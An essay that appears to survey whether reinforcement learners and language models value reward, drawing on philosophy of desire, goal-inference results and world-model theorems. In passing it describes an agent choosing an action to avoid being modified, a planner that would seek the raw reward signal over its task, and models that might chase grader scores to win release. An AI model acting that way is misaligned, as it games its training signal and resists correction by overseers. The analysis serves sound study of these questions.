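The perverse agent is perhaps less worrying than it sounds, because engineers often write programs that minimise a cost and treat this as essentially the same as maximising its negative. Incompetence is the more practical problem, because an agent that paces between cells 2 and 3 may like it there or may keep forgetting which way it was going. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue informally that a sensible account of a human's aims and biases would be more complex than the useless ones, but they present this as a conjecture.

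### Which behaviour can look like the pursuit of a goal?

The "intentional stance" is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which systems fit that treatment perfectly. They describe a system only by its inputs and outputs and pair it with an environment that includes a condition for success. A policy is optimal if no other has a higher chance of succeeding at least once. They prove that a policy is uniquely optimal for some such environment if and only if it is deterministic.

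To show that every deterministic policy can be uniquely optimal, the proof constructs an environment for each one. At each step, the environment sends a random observation, and the system has a three-in-four chance of success if it has always acted as the policy would, but no chance after a single deviation. The policy is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while any other policy has some chance of failing. A policy that chooses at random can't be uniquely optimal, because it is a mixture of other policies. Its chance of success is the average of theirs, so at least one of them does at least as well.

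Agents with limited memory are an exception. A driver who must take the second exit from a motorway, but can't remember whether they have already passed one, does best to turn off with probability one half at every exit. This succeeds a quarter of the time, and no other policy without memory does as well.

For unrestricted policies, determinism is a very weak requirement that even a wind-up toy meets. So an observer who proves that some goal makes an agent's behaviour uniquely optimal has learned only that the agent doesn't choose at random. To conclude anything more interesting, the observer has to limit the goals and environments considered, for example to those that someone would have thought of before seeing the behaviour.

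In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (November 2026), Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig consider a person who has one of a finite number of goals, and an observer who knows how the person would act on each. Two goals belong to the same class if they lead to the same action probabilities in every situation that could arise. They prove that the events the observer sees give exactly as much information about the goal as about its class. If a hundred goals lead to only two behaviours, watching can therefore yield at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Picking out one of a hundred equally likely goals would take 6.6 bits.

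In the corridor, "reach cell 5", "never move left" and "get as far as possible from cell 1" belong to one class, so an observer cannot tell them apart from the agent's behaviour. But the classes depend on which situations can arise. Suppose a door in the left-hand wall led straight from cell 1 to cell 5. An agent in cell 1 that never moves left would ignore the door, while an agent trying to achieve either of the other goals quickly would go through it. Researchers testing what trained models are pursuing look for situations of this kind.

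An agent's goal can be hard to infer because different goals can share an optimal action, and because different actions can have the same outcome. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random one-step choices with eight actions and five possible goals. In a third of them, at least two goals had the same optimal action. On average, this overlap removed only 0.14 of the 2.32 bits needed to identify the goal, while the randomness of outcomes removed 1.69. An observer who can see the actions, rather than only their outcomes, avoids the second loss.

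### Does identifying a reward show that the agent represents it?

Suppose the agent is optimal, the experiments are ideal, and Amin and Singh's procedure returns the right reward function. The observer can then say which reward would justify the agent's choices, but the agent need not contain that reward. An engineer could have solved every test environment in advance, written the best moves for each on a card, and given the agent the cards and an index. The procedure would recover the engineer's reward function from the agent's moves, although that function appears on none of the cards. Like the single card in the corridor, the stack carries information about reward without explicitly representing it.

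The procedure returns a reward function even for a toy that always picks the same action. The toy would seem indifferent between any two cells, so the observer would have to choose a "best" and a "worst" cell arbitrarily. Amin and Singh accept this, since they guarantee a correct answer only for agents whose reward varies from state to state.

One response is to examine internal states as well as behaviour. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) defines a test for whether a physical system's internal workings are consistent with interpreting it as a rational agent solving a POMDP, a decision process in which the agent can't observe the state directly. The system passes for a given problem if its internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about what it can't see, if they change as those beliefs should with new inputs, and if its actions are optimal given the beliefs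 and the goal. This is stricter than a test of behaviour alone, because two systems with the same outputs can differ in whether their internal states fit a given interpretation. But the person applying the test supplies the goal. The wind-up toy passes for a trivial problem with one hidden state, in which moving right is always best, even though no part of the toy represents the reward.

The stack of cards covers only the environments that the engineer foresaw. An agent that acts well in an unlimited range of new environments must work out its moves from something more compact. This might be a model of how the world works, which an observer can recover from the policy under some conditions, but such a model need not include a reward.

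## When does a representation of reward amount to valuing reward?

Researchers who find a representation of reward inside an agent still have to determine whether the agent values reward or only has information about it. A bookmaker may know which horse is likely to win without caring which one does. Likewise, a language model may be able to describe exactly what its grader rewards without being inclined to produce it.

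An agent can also be disposed towards something it does not represent. Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, mentions that sea slugs eat almost anything, but a hormone released while they lay eggs suppresses their eating and so keeps them from eating the eggs. The slug reliably spares its eggs without representing them as worth sparing.

### Dennett's chess program

Daniel Dennett once heard the designer of a chess program complain that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The description was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet Dennett pointed out that nothing in the rival program explicitly represented this thought. The same puzzle would arise if the designer had said that the program wanted its queen out early.

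Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, describes two ways a chess program could come to bring its queen out too early. The program may consider its weakest pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favours aggressive moves, which are hard to find in the opening, the program will reach the queen too soon. Alternatively, it may have poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that in this second case, bringing the queen out is really the opponent's goal.

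Dennett distinguished explicit, tacit and implicit representation, which Spitzer (2016) illustrates with a pocket calculator in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*. A calculator that looked up 2 + 2 in a stored table would represent the answer explicitly, since it would contain an item with that meaning and use it. An ordinary calculator has no such table, but its circuits work in a way that conforms to arithmetic, so it represents the rules tacitly. Implicit representation covers whatever follows logically from the explicit items. For example, the planner in the corridor explicitly represents a model and a reward function, which together imply every entry in the Q-table. Implicit information is less useful the more calculation it takes to derive. The rules of chess imply the best move in every position, but no player can work out all of those moves.

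Spitzer argues that tacit representations are genuine representations, because they carry information and have the function of doing so. By that standard, the card with four arrows might tacitly represent how to reach cell 5. But this is know-how, and it doesn't make cell 5 a goal. Cummins compares a similar case to driving directions such as "two lefts, a right". These lead from your house to his, but nobody could work out where he lives from them alone, and if the landmarks move, they may lead somewhere else.

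### Wanting as the best explanation of behaviour

Philosophers disagree about whether a desire has to be a distinct state inside the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes an interpretationist view, on which a desire belongs to the whole creature, which has it if it behaves enough like something with that desire. On this view, Dennett's chess program may well want to get its queen out early. MacDermott and colleagues have turned a similar idea into a measure of goal-directedness. As Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) summarise it in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, a system is directed at a goal to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming it is optimising for that goal.

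Several aims fit an optimal policy's moves in the unaltered corridor, so the interpreter has to consider altered corridors. If the reward moves to the wall in cell 1, a policy that has stopped learning still goes right, so interpreting it as wanting reward gives bad predictions. But if the learning algorithm is still running and occasionally tries an unusual move, the system will eventually go left. An observer who checked once a month would predict well by assuming that the system goes wherever the reward is. An interpretationist could therefore say that the learning system wants reward, although the policy it contains at any given moment does not.

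This view implies the same verdict for the card and the finished Q-table, since they produce the same moves in every corridor. Anyone who thinks that comparing 0.81 with 0.6561 brings an agent closer to wanting something needs an account of wanting that considers the agent's internal computation.

### Desires that work together with beliefs

Functional accounts identify a desire by its role, which Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes as combining with belief to produce action. In Michael Smith's version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. For example, someone who wants a mango and believes there is one in the fridge goes to the fridge. If they learn that the fridge is empty, the same desire leads them to go to the shop instead.

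The card fails this test because it contains no beliefs about what leads to what. The Q-table is harder to classify. Its entry of 0.81 combines how good the outcome is with how far away it is, so it contains no separate value for the outcome that a new belief about the route could be combined with. Spurrett's notion of a preference fits the table better. For Spurrett, preferences represent the expected worth of available actions or states and serve to help an agent choose efficiently. They require less than desires do. They need not represent any goal, and an agent that cannot learn could in principle have them.

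Spurrett also argues that preferences need an abstract common scale, because an animal may have to weigh water at a safe pool against food and mates at a dangerous one. No concrete quantity, such as calories, measures all of these. The animal uses the scale to compare its options, but it wants the water or the food, not a high number on the scale. An agent can likewise choose actions by their expected return without aiming for return.

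The planner comes closest to having desires in the functional sense. If someone builds a door from cell 1 to cell 5 and the planner's model includes it, the planner will use the door. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* makes a similar distinction, attributing minimal agency to reinforcement learners in general and a richer kind to those that use a model to search ahead.

Even so, the planner does not value the reward signal. Its reward function assigns 1 to entering cell 5. If the engineer disconnects the pressure plate and the planner learns of this, it will still walk to cell 5, because the signal appears nowhere in its calculations. An agent can therefore contain an exact copy of the reward function, plan with it, and be indifferent to the reward signal. To value the signal, the agent would need to model it as an event with causes and score plans by whether that event occurs.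 The essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* claims more broadly that an agent trained by reward to plan ahead is trying to do something, but generally not to maximise the reward signal.

A standard objection to functional accounts of desire is that they count too many states as desires. The philosopher Dennis Stampe imagined a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault, and this belief makes him more likely to serve that way. He is disposed to double fault, but he doesn't want to. Some philosophers reply that a desire must have the function of producing its result, and Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, cites the idea that part of a desire's function is to motivate action in combination with beliefs. This excludes the tennis player's belief, because its function is not to cause double faults. But being selected for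 an effect is not enough for wanting it. Evolution kept hearts because they helped animals reproduce, and hearts don't want offspring. Similarly, a trained policy need not want reward just because training kept whatever led to reward.

### Schroeder's reward theory

Timothy Schroeder explains desire in terms of learning instead of action. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, sets out the version that Schroeder published with Nomy Arpaly in 2014. In that version, to desire something intrinsically (for its own sake) is to "constitute" it as a reward, and a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. The brain's reward system continually compares the reward it is receiving with the reward it expected. It strengthens behaviour that led to a better result than expected and weakens behaviour that led to a worse one.

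Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps back at the right moment and sees his partner smile. If the smile causes Juan's brain to produce a positive learning signal, then he wanted the smile, or perhaps the approval behind it. Since people still have desires while asleep, the theory identifies a desire with a lasting arrangement in which a representation of the desired thing, if it occurs, will contribute to a learning signal.

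The philosopher Warren Quinn invented a character called Radioman, who turns on every radio he encounters but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. He doesn't seem to want the radios on. One attraction of Schroeder's theory is that it can accommodate this, because it holds that a disposition to act is not enough for a desire. Similarly, an agent that always moves right has a disposition to move right, but that alone doesn't show that it wants to.

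On this theory, Juan wants approval. The learning signal is part of the mechanism of that desire, not its object, so a system trained by reward does not necessarily want reward. *Three Faces of Desire*, a review of Schroeder's 2004 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, makes the same point in general terms: the rewards are the objects whose representations tend to contribute to such signals. In the corridor, the learning system would want to reach cell 5 if the plate's output counts as its representation of being there. It would want the signal for its own sake only if a representation of the signal drove its learning. The program that issues the reward is often separate from the policy, so the desire would belong to the policy, grader and learning algorithm together.

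*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* compares a learning planner to an agent with desires plus a little demon that manipulates them. The reward process belongs to the demon, and the agent's desires are whatever the demon has produced so far. For the agent that earned reward for collecting coins and learned to run to the right, Schroeder's theory suggests that the whole learning system wants coins, while the essay's comparison suggests that the agent wants to go right.

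Pober still explains desire in terms of the reward system, but on his account, to desire something is for the system to predict that it will be rewarding. In one example, Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child, buys one with his mouth watering, and finds it far too sweet. The original theory implies that Homer did not want the bar, although its defenders can say that he wanted a certain taste and was wrong about where to find it. Pober thinks it more natural to say that Homer wanted the bar. He also argues that a desire has to cause action before its object arrives, whereas the system registers received reward only on arrival. Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected identifying desires with predictions because predictions, unlike desires, can be true or false. Pober replies that a desire can also represent how things will be.

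### Can a frozen policy want anything?

Developers often freeze a policy before release, so its weights, the numbers that training adjusted, no longer change. The accounts disagree most about such policies. In the table, the interpreter has seen how each agent behaves in altered corridors, and both planners can take in new information about the corridor even though their weights are fixed.

| Agent | Interpretationist: what does it want? | Functional | Schroeder's theory |
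|---|---|---|---|
| Card with four arrows | To go right | Nothing | Nothing |
| Q-comparer, still learning | Reward, in the long run | Unclear | To reach cell 5 |
| Q-comparer, frozen | To go right | Unclear | Nothing |
| Frozen planner that scores plans by arrival in cell 5 | To reach cell 5 | To reach cell 5 | Nothing |
| Frozen planner that scores plans by the reward signal | The signal | The signal | Nothing |

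On Schroeder's theory, a frozen agent has no desires because nothing that happens to it can drive learning. Possible exceptions are frozen networks that adjust to rewards by using their short-term memory. If a developer only pauses the updates, a defender might say that the agent still has desires because the arrangement for learning is still in place. But that arrangement is gone if the developer ships the policy without the learning algorithm. The frozen Q-comparer still predicts reward, but it has no desire on Pober's version either, because his full definition also requires that signs of the desired thing produce a learning signal, and in a frozen agent they don't.

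The last row of the table is the hardest case for the theory. This planner would walk away from cell 5 to bump into a wall with a loose wire behind it, purely for the signal, yet the theory implies that it wants nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, conversely, a creature unable by nature to move or feel could still have desires if it could represent and learn in the right way. Schroeder accepts such results because he is trying to identify what in the brain underlies the familiar effects of desire, and he may be right about brains. But the functional account is more useful for deciding whether to trust the planner, because that decision depends on what the planner will do.

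### Objections to looking for goals at all

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal states. Their running example is a maze containing a mouse that may or may not want cheese. If there is no cheese in the maze, every route is equally good for getting it, and a mouse that wanders at random looks the same as one that is searching. If there is cheese and the mouse eats it, it may have wanted that piece, or any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. An agent that seeks "reward" might likewise be after a number in a training program, a favourable judgement by the grader, or the change to its weights that follows.

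Looking inside the mouse brings other difficulties. Two mice may pursue cheese through quite different internal processes, so a test developed on one may fail on the other. A mouse might also be aware only of searching for something yellow, in which case its goal is not fully encoded in its head. To illustrate the problem, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then trained other classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights, and these did no better than chance.

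Rajcic and Søgaard infer that goals are not directly encoded, which is more than the experiment supports. The small networks sorted points into classes and did not pursue goals. The classifiers applied to these networks also received only their weights, not the activity those weights produce when a network is running. The problem of granularity is still real, and a sensible response is to test particular contrasts instead of looking for *the* goal. For example, someone who suspects that the mouse is after yellow things can put out some yellow wax. This test won't distinguish a mouse that always wants cheese from one that wants it only on weekdays unless someone runs it on a weekend, but few practical questions need that much precision.

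### Reward as an end and as a means

Among agents that pursue reward, some may want it for its own sake and others for what it brings. Philosophers call these desires intrinsic and instrumental, and writers on AI often say "terminal" instead of "intrinsic". The agent that preferred corner B pursued reward instrumentally, since going to corner A protected it from modification. A language model might seek high scores because it wants its developer to release it, or because it wants to help users and treats the score as a guide to what helps them.

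An agent can want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. It also describes "realizer" desires, in which someone wants a thing because it is an instance of something they want for its own sake. For example, a person who wants to be civil may want to hold their tongue because doing so is itself civil. A model that wanted to do its job well might likewise want to pass the grader's tests because it regards passing them as doing the job well.

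An instrumental desire for reward depends on a belief about what reward leads to, and it should disappear with that belief. During the first two episodes, an observer could not have distinguished the agent on the grid from one with a terminal desire for reward. Once modification was no longer possible, the agent on the grid stopped going to A, whereas an agent with a terminal desire would have kept going there for as long as A was rewarded.

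### If reward and its usual causes came apart

These distinctions add conditions to the counterfactual criterion, under which an agent values reward if it would pursue reward rather than reward's usual causes when the two no longer occurred together. The agent must know that they no longer occur together and be able to obtain either. The test shows that the desire is terminal only if the reward is also useless for getting anything else the agent wants.

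An agent can value reward to a greater or lesser degree. Suppose an agent understands the loose wire behind the wall in cell 1 and gives weight w to receiving the signal and 1 − w to being in cell 5. Either event ends the episode. While the pressure plate works, reaching cell 5 also produces the signal, so from cell 1 it is worth 0.729 after discounting, while the wall is worth w. The agent chooses the wall only if w is above 0.729, so a test with a working plate would miss an agent that cared somewhat more about the signal than about the cell. If the engineer also disconnects the plate, cell 5 is worth only 0.729(1 − w), and the agent chooses the wall if w is above 0.42. From cells 2, 3 and 4, the thresholds are 0.47, 0.53 and 0.58. An observer can therefore estimate roughly how much the agent cares about the signal by checking which cells it heads for the wall from.

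The agent must know about the change, because a planner that walks to cell 5 without having been told about the wire may still value the signal above everything else. Habit can also make an agent seem to value the signal when it doesn't. If training had rewarded an agent thousands of times for bumping into the wall, it might keep doing so after someone removed the wire, whether or not it had ever wanted the signal. Experiments on language models therefore try to change what a model believes its grader rewards, then check whether its behaviour changes to match.

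## Does reaching many different goals require an internal model of the world or of reward?

Each agent in the corridor so far has had only one task, which it can do with a card of four arrows. An agent that can pursue many goals on request needs more. Several theorems address what such an agent must contain. The strongest concern information about how actions change the world, and they imply much less about reward.

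### The Good Regulator Theorem

The oldest of these theorems comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that anything that controls a system well must model it. They hoped to give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain is a regulator that helps an animal survive.

Their set-up consists of events in a system, events in a regulator, and the outcomes that the two produce together. Suppose the weather outside a room can be cold, mild or hot, and the regulator can run a heater, run a fan or do nothing. The outcome is the temperature of the room. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of their unpredictability, as low as possible. (By this standard, holding the room at a constant 50°C is as good as holding it at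 20°C.)

Now suppose that in cold weather the regulator sometimes runs the heater and sometimes doesn't, and the two actions lead to different temperatures. It could make the temperature more predictable by more often choosing the action that leads to the more common one, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore choose at random only between actions with the same outcome. It would do equally well, and be simpler, if it always took the same one. So the simplest optimal regulator has a fixed response to each event in the system, and Conant and Ashby call this rule from events to responses a model. They concede that other optimal regulators may not be models, but consider those unnecessarily complex.

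The weakness is that the rule may assign the same response to every event. If a well-insulated cellar stays at 12°C in any weather as long as the door is shut, the simplest optimal regulator keeps the door shut, and this definition counts it as a model of the weather. In the same sense, the policy that always outputs "right" is a model of the corridor. The essay *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* suggests that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the theorem shows only that the regulator has a deterministic policy, which they don't regard as meaningful evidence of a model.

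A more demanding result from control engineering is the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) states that, under suitable assumptions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a dynamical copy of whatever generates them. For example, suppose a car's cruise control opens the throttle in proportion to how far the speed is below its target. On a long hill, the car would stay slightly below the target speed, because the controller gives no extra throttle at that speed. Engineers fix this by having the controller also keep a running total of past shortfalls. When the car reaches its target speed, the total stops changing and continues to supply the throttle that the hill requires. The hill is a constant disturbance, and the running total can produce a constant output by itself. To cancel a steady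 hum, a controller would need a component that oscillates at the same frequency.

Both results depend on what counts as a model. In *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, Thobani argues that their definitions are permissive enough to include systems that use no model. Thobani requires a model to make predictions that represent variables in the target system, in a form the agent can use. The running total in the cruise control would probably fail this test, since it matches the hill but predicts nothing about it.

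Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, call an agent a good regulator if, from a suitable starting point, it and its environment stay forever within a set of good states. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator's internal states as beliefs about the environment, which the agent updates consistently as it senses things. They accept that such a model can be trivial, since an agent with only one internal state has a "belief" that never changes. The beliefs also depend on which states the observer has chosen to call good.

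### How can an agent's choices reveal a world model?

Richens and colleagues exclude the trivial cases by requiring competence at many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities, and some route from every state to every other. The agent can see the state, and its policy is goal-conditioned, meaning that it takes a description of a goal as an input and selects actions for that goal. The environment has no reward function.

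The simplest goals require certain states or actions to occur now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these simple goals, and its depth is the number of them in the sequence. A goal can also consist of alternatives joined by "or". An agent is competent to depth n with failure rate δ if, for every goal up to that depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.5, it must succeed at least half as often as an optimal agent.

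A goal that can be met in more than one way is informative because the agent has to choose. Suppose a competent maintenance robot can either repair a machine or fetch an engineer. If it goes straight to the engineer, we can infer that a repair is unlikely to work. Richens and colleagues use choices like this to measure how likely an action is to work.

Suppose that the floor of cell 2 is slippery, so that moving right takes the agent to cell 3 with probability P and otherwise leaves it in place, and that cell 5 no longer ends the episode. To measure P, an observer picks a number of attempts N and a threshold k, and gives the agent a goal it can meet in either of two ways. It can move left first and then make N attempts to move right from cell 2, of which at most k succeed, or it can move right first and then make N such attempts, of which more than k succeed. The observer records the first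 move, then repeats the test with k raised by one.

The agent can always return to cell 2 for another attempt, and it cannot affect whether an attempt succeeds. An optimal agent therefore only has to decide which alternative is more likely, and its first move shows which one it chose. As k rises, "at most k" becomes more likely, and the agent switches to it when k reaches the median number of successes.

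If P is 0.7 and N is 10, the chance of more than 6 successes is 65%, and the chance of more than 7 is 38%. An optimal agent therefore starts by moving right for every threshold up to 6, and by moving left from 7 onwards. An observer who knows nothing about the floor can divide 7 by 10 and conclude that P is about 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 can pick the worse alternative at a threshold of 7, because its 38% chance is just above 0.6 times the better alternative's 62%, but it has to choose correctly at every other threshold. It might therefore switch at 8, and the observer would get 0.8.

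Repeating this for every state, action and possible next state gives estimates P̂ of all the transition probabilities, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. They prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

A test with N attempts has depth 2N + 1, because each attempt takes two steps and the first move adds one. This is why the formula contains n − 1 and has a 2 in the numerator. The rest of the formula comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random count can fall far from its average.

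| P | Depth n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 101 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 101 | 0 | 0.0045 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a hundredth as often as the best possible agent reveals P to within 0.1 if the goals are long enough. But for the rare event in the last row, the possible error is more than four times P, so even an optimal agent at this depth need not encode whether the event ever happens.

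Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents that had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With the goal depth set to 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. However, these agents planned with an explicit model that the procedure had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it doesn't show whether agents built without a model acquire one.

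The theorem also requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal myopic agent, whose goals concern only the next step, need not have a world model. Suppose the agent must reach the garden in one step through one of two doors. It will choose door A whether the doors work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.1. If both doors work equally often, either choice is optimal, so we cannot use the agent's choice to rule out any probability for door A.

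### Unfamiliar environments, hidden states and random choices

This theorem is about agents that are given new goals in a familiar environment. In an earlier paper (2024), Richens and Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in the environment itself must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose the temperature of a room and the needle of its thermometer always move together. An agent that only receives new goals can plan well by predicting both, without knowing which one drives the other. An agent that must also cope with someone jamming the needle has to know that the temperature drives it.

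Two papers from 2026 relax the assumptions that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves a similar bound for policies that can act at random, as long as the failure rate is below one half. These tests need some such limit because an agent that tosses a coin for its first move reveals nothing, yet always does at least half as well as possible.

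Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The agent might choose between succeeding r times in a row and failing s times in a row. On the slippery floor, with P = 0.7, an optimal agent prefers three successes in a row (34%) to a single failure (30%), but prefers a single failure to four successes in a row (24%). These two preferences imply that P is between 0.68 and 0.72.

Cifuentes's result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. After its first move, the agent can wander at random until it has made all its attempts, so it only needs to know which alternative is more likely. It may achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating the goals in terms of the real states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might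 also make the result false.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces competence at every goal with low average regret across the tests, again for policies that may choose at random. (Nayebi also derives what an agent must remember when it can't see the whole state.) The idea is that wrong choices are expensive only when the odds are clear. An agent that picks the 49% alternative over the 51% one loses about 4% of its possible success, while one that picks 10% over 90% loses 89%. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most of the clear cases right. In one version of the bound, the average error in the estimated probabilities is at most about

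1.73/√N + 1.5 × (average regret),

plus a small term that shrinks like 1/N. With 10,000 attempts per test and an average regret of 0.02, this comes to about 0.05. More attempts reduce the first term but leave the second alone.

Nayebi recovers the effect of each action, but this leaves some questions about the environment open, such as whether an agent that has just slipped would also have slipped on that occasion if it had chosen a different action.

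### How much does one reward function require?

Everything above assumes many goals. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, instead ask how much an observer learns about an environment from a policy that is optimal for one known reward function. They assume that the reward depends only on the state and differs between at least two states, that the policy is deterministic and has no memory, and that the observer starts by treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely.

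With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ such policies. In almost every environment exactly one of them is optimal, because a tie would require an exact coincidence between real numbers. Each policy is also optimal in the same share of environments. If the effects of "left" and "right" are swapped in cell 2, the new optimal policy makes the opposite choice there and is otherwise the same. Learning which policy is optimal therefore narrows the possible environments to one part in mⁿ, which is exactly n log₂ m bits of information.

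An environment with ten states and four actions has about a million possible policies, so knowing which one is optimal gives 20 bits of information. The environment has 360 free transition probabilities, nine for each of the 40 combinations of state and action. The optimal policy gives an average of about an eighteenth of a bit per probability, but specifying even one probability exactly could take infinitely many bits.

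The answer is the same for every discount factor, and even for an agent that looks only one step ahead, provided it might start in any state. This is consistent with what Richens and colleagues prove about myopic agents. If an agent chooses door A over door B, its choice shows that A is at least as likely as B to lead to the garden, but doesn't limit either probability by itself.

The formula also applies to constant policies such as "always move right". That policy is one of the million, so an observer who learns that it is optimal gains 20 bits too. As with the wind-up toy, the information comes from being told that the policy is optimal. The same is true of the recovery theorems, where the observer has to know that the agent is competent, but luck is less likely to explain that competence. A policy picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of being optimal for a single reward function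 in this environment, and a far smaller chance of getting thousands of either-or goals right. If an agent can do that, its designers or its training almost certainly put information about the environment into it.

### What do these theorems imply about reward?

None of the theorems recovers a reward function. Richens and colleagues compare their procedure with planning, which derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which derives a goal from a world model and a policy. Their procedure derives a world model from a policy and its goals, and the observer must already know those goals. An agent that understands its environment perfectly but has no goal until someone gives it one is fully consistent with their theorem.

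At a minimum, an optimal goal-conditioned policy must respond differently to goals A and B in any state where no action is optimal for both. By definition, the policy takes an action that is optimal for whichever goal it receives, so if it took the same action for both goals, that action would be optimal for both. Something inside the agent must therefore differ by the time it acts. This also holds for policies that choose at random, because an optimal policy can only choose among optimal actions, and the two goals have none in common in that state.

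A nearly optimal agent must also respond to the goal it is given, if its regret is low enough. Suppose an agent in cell 3 may have to reach either cell 1 or cell 5, with a reward of 1 for arriving and γ at 0.9. Starting in the correct direction earns a discounted reward of 0.9, and starting in the wrong one earns 0.729. If the agent ignores the goal and moves right with probability p, its regret is 0.171p when the goal is cell 1 and 0.171(1 − p) when it is cell 5. If the two goals are equally likely, the average regret is 0.0855 whatever p is. An agent with a lower average regret must therefore be responding to the goal.

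An agent need not distinguish between goals that never require different actions in the same cell. If an episode ends as soon as the agent arrives at its goal, one card with arrows pointing right in cells 1 to 4 and left in cell 5 is optimal for reaching either cell 4 or cell 5. Any two neighbouring cells can share a card, so an agent that can reach any of the five cells on request needs only three cards.

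The same reasoning applies if the request describes a reward function. Suppose that arriving in cell 5 gives a reward of 1, arriving in cell 1 gives x, and either ends the episode. The agent receives x as an input. It should go left from cell 2 if x is above 0.81, from cell 3 if x is above 1, and from cell 4 if x is above about 1.23. An agent that is optimal for every x must therefore detect which of four ranges x falls in, but it doesn't need to distinguish an x of 2 from an x of 200. It could act optimally using four cards and a rule for choosing between them, without estimating a return.

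### Does recoverable information have to be explicitly represented?

A trained network's actions depend on its internal activity, so any information in its policy must be present in some form inside the network. The theorems do not specify this form. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that they have shown the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan.

A lookup table can pass these tests without predicting anything, just as Amin and Singh's procedure would recover a reward function from a stack of cards that represents none. In an environment with ten states and four actions, there are 400 transition probabilities to measure. With 50 attempts per test, the threshold can take 51 values, so the complete set of tests has 20,400 correct first moves. An engineer could calculate these in advance and store them, along with directions from each state to every other. An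 observer could then recover every transition probability to within about 0.07, although no entry in the table stands for a probability.

Like the cards, such a table covers only what the engineer foresaw, and according to Cifuentes the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. Because storage is limited, a very general agent is more likely to plan with a world model than to rely on a table, but the theorems don't prove this. Researchers can look for more direct evidence by altering what seems to be a network's representation of the world and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

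Even an agent that plans in this way need not represent the reward that trained it. It would probably estimate its chance of achieving the goal it has just received, which is an expected return if success counts as reward. But the goal comes from the request, and a request to reach cell 5 contains nothing about the reward signal. The same moves reach cell 5 and obtain the signal unless something like the loose wire separates the two. As Nayebi observes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction that none of its goals depend on.

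## When must a policy keep track of the rewards it receives?

The agents in the previous section received their goals as inputs. An agent may instead have to learn what earns reward while it acts, and sometimes its only evidence is the reward it has received so far. If that evidence affects which later action is best, a policy that ignores past rewards cannot be optimal. This is the clearest case in which a policy must carry information about reward to perform well.

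### A bandit whose good arm changes

A two-armed bandit is a choice between two slot machines, called arms. Suppose the good arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 and the other does so with probability 0.2. An episode consists of many pulls, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

If the left arm is good in every episode, a policy can always pull left without ever reading a reward. It earns 0.8 per pull on average, and no policy does better.

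Now suppose a hidden coin toss before each episode decides which arm is good. A policy that ignores past rewards pulls the good arm half the time on average, whatever pattern its pulls follow, so its average reward is 0.5. A policy that uses past rewards can soon identify the good arm, and its average reward approaches 0.8.

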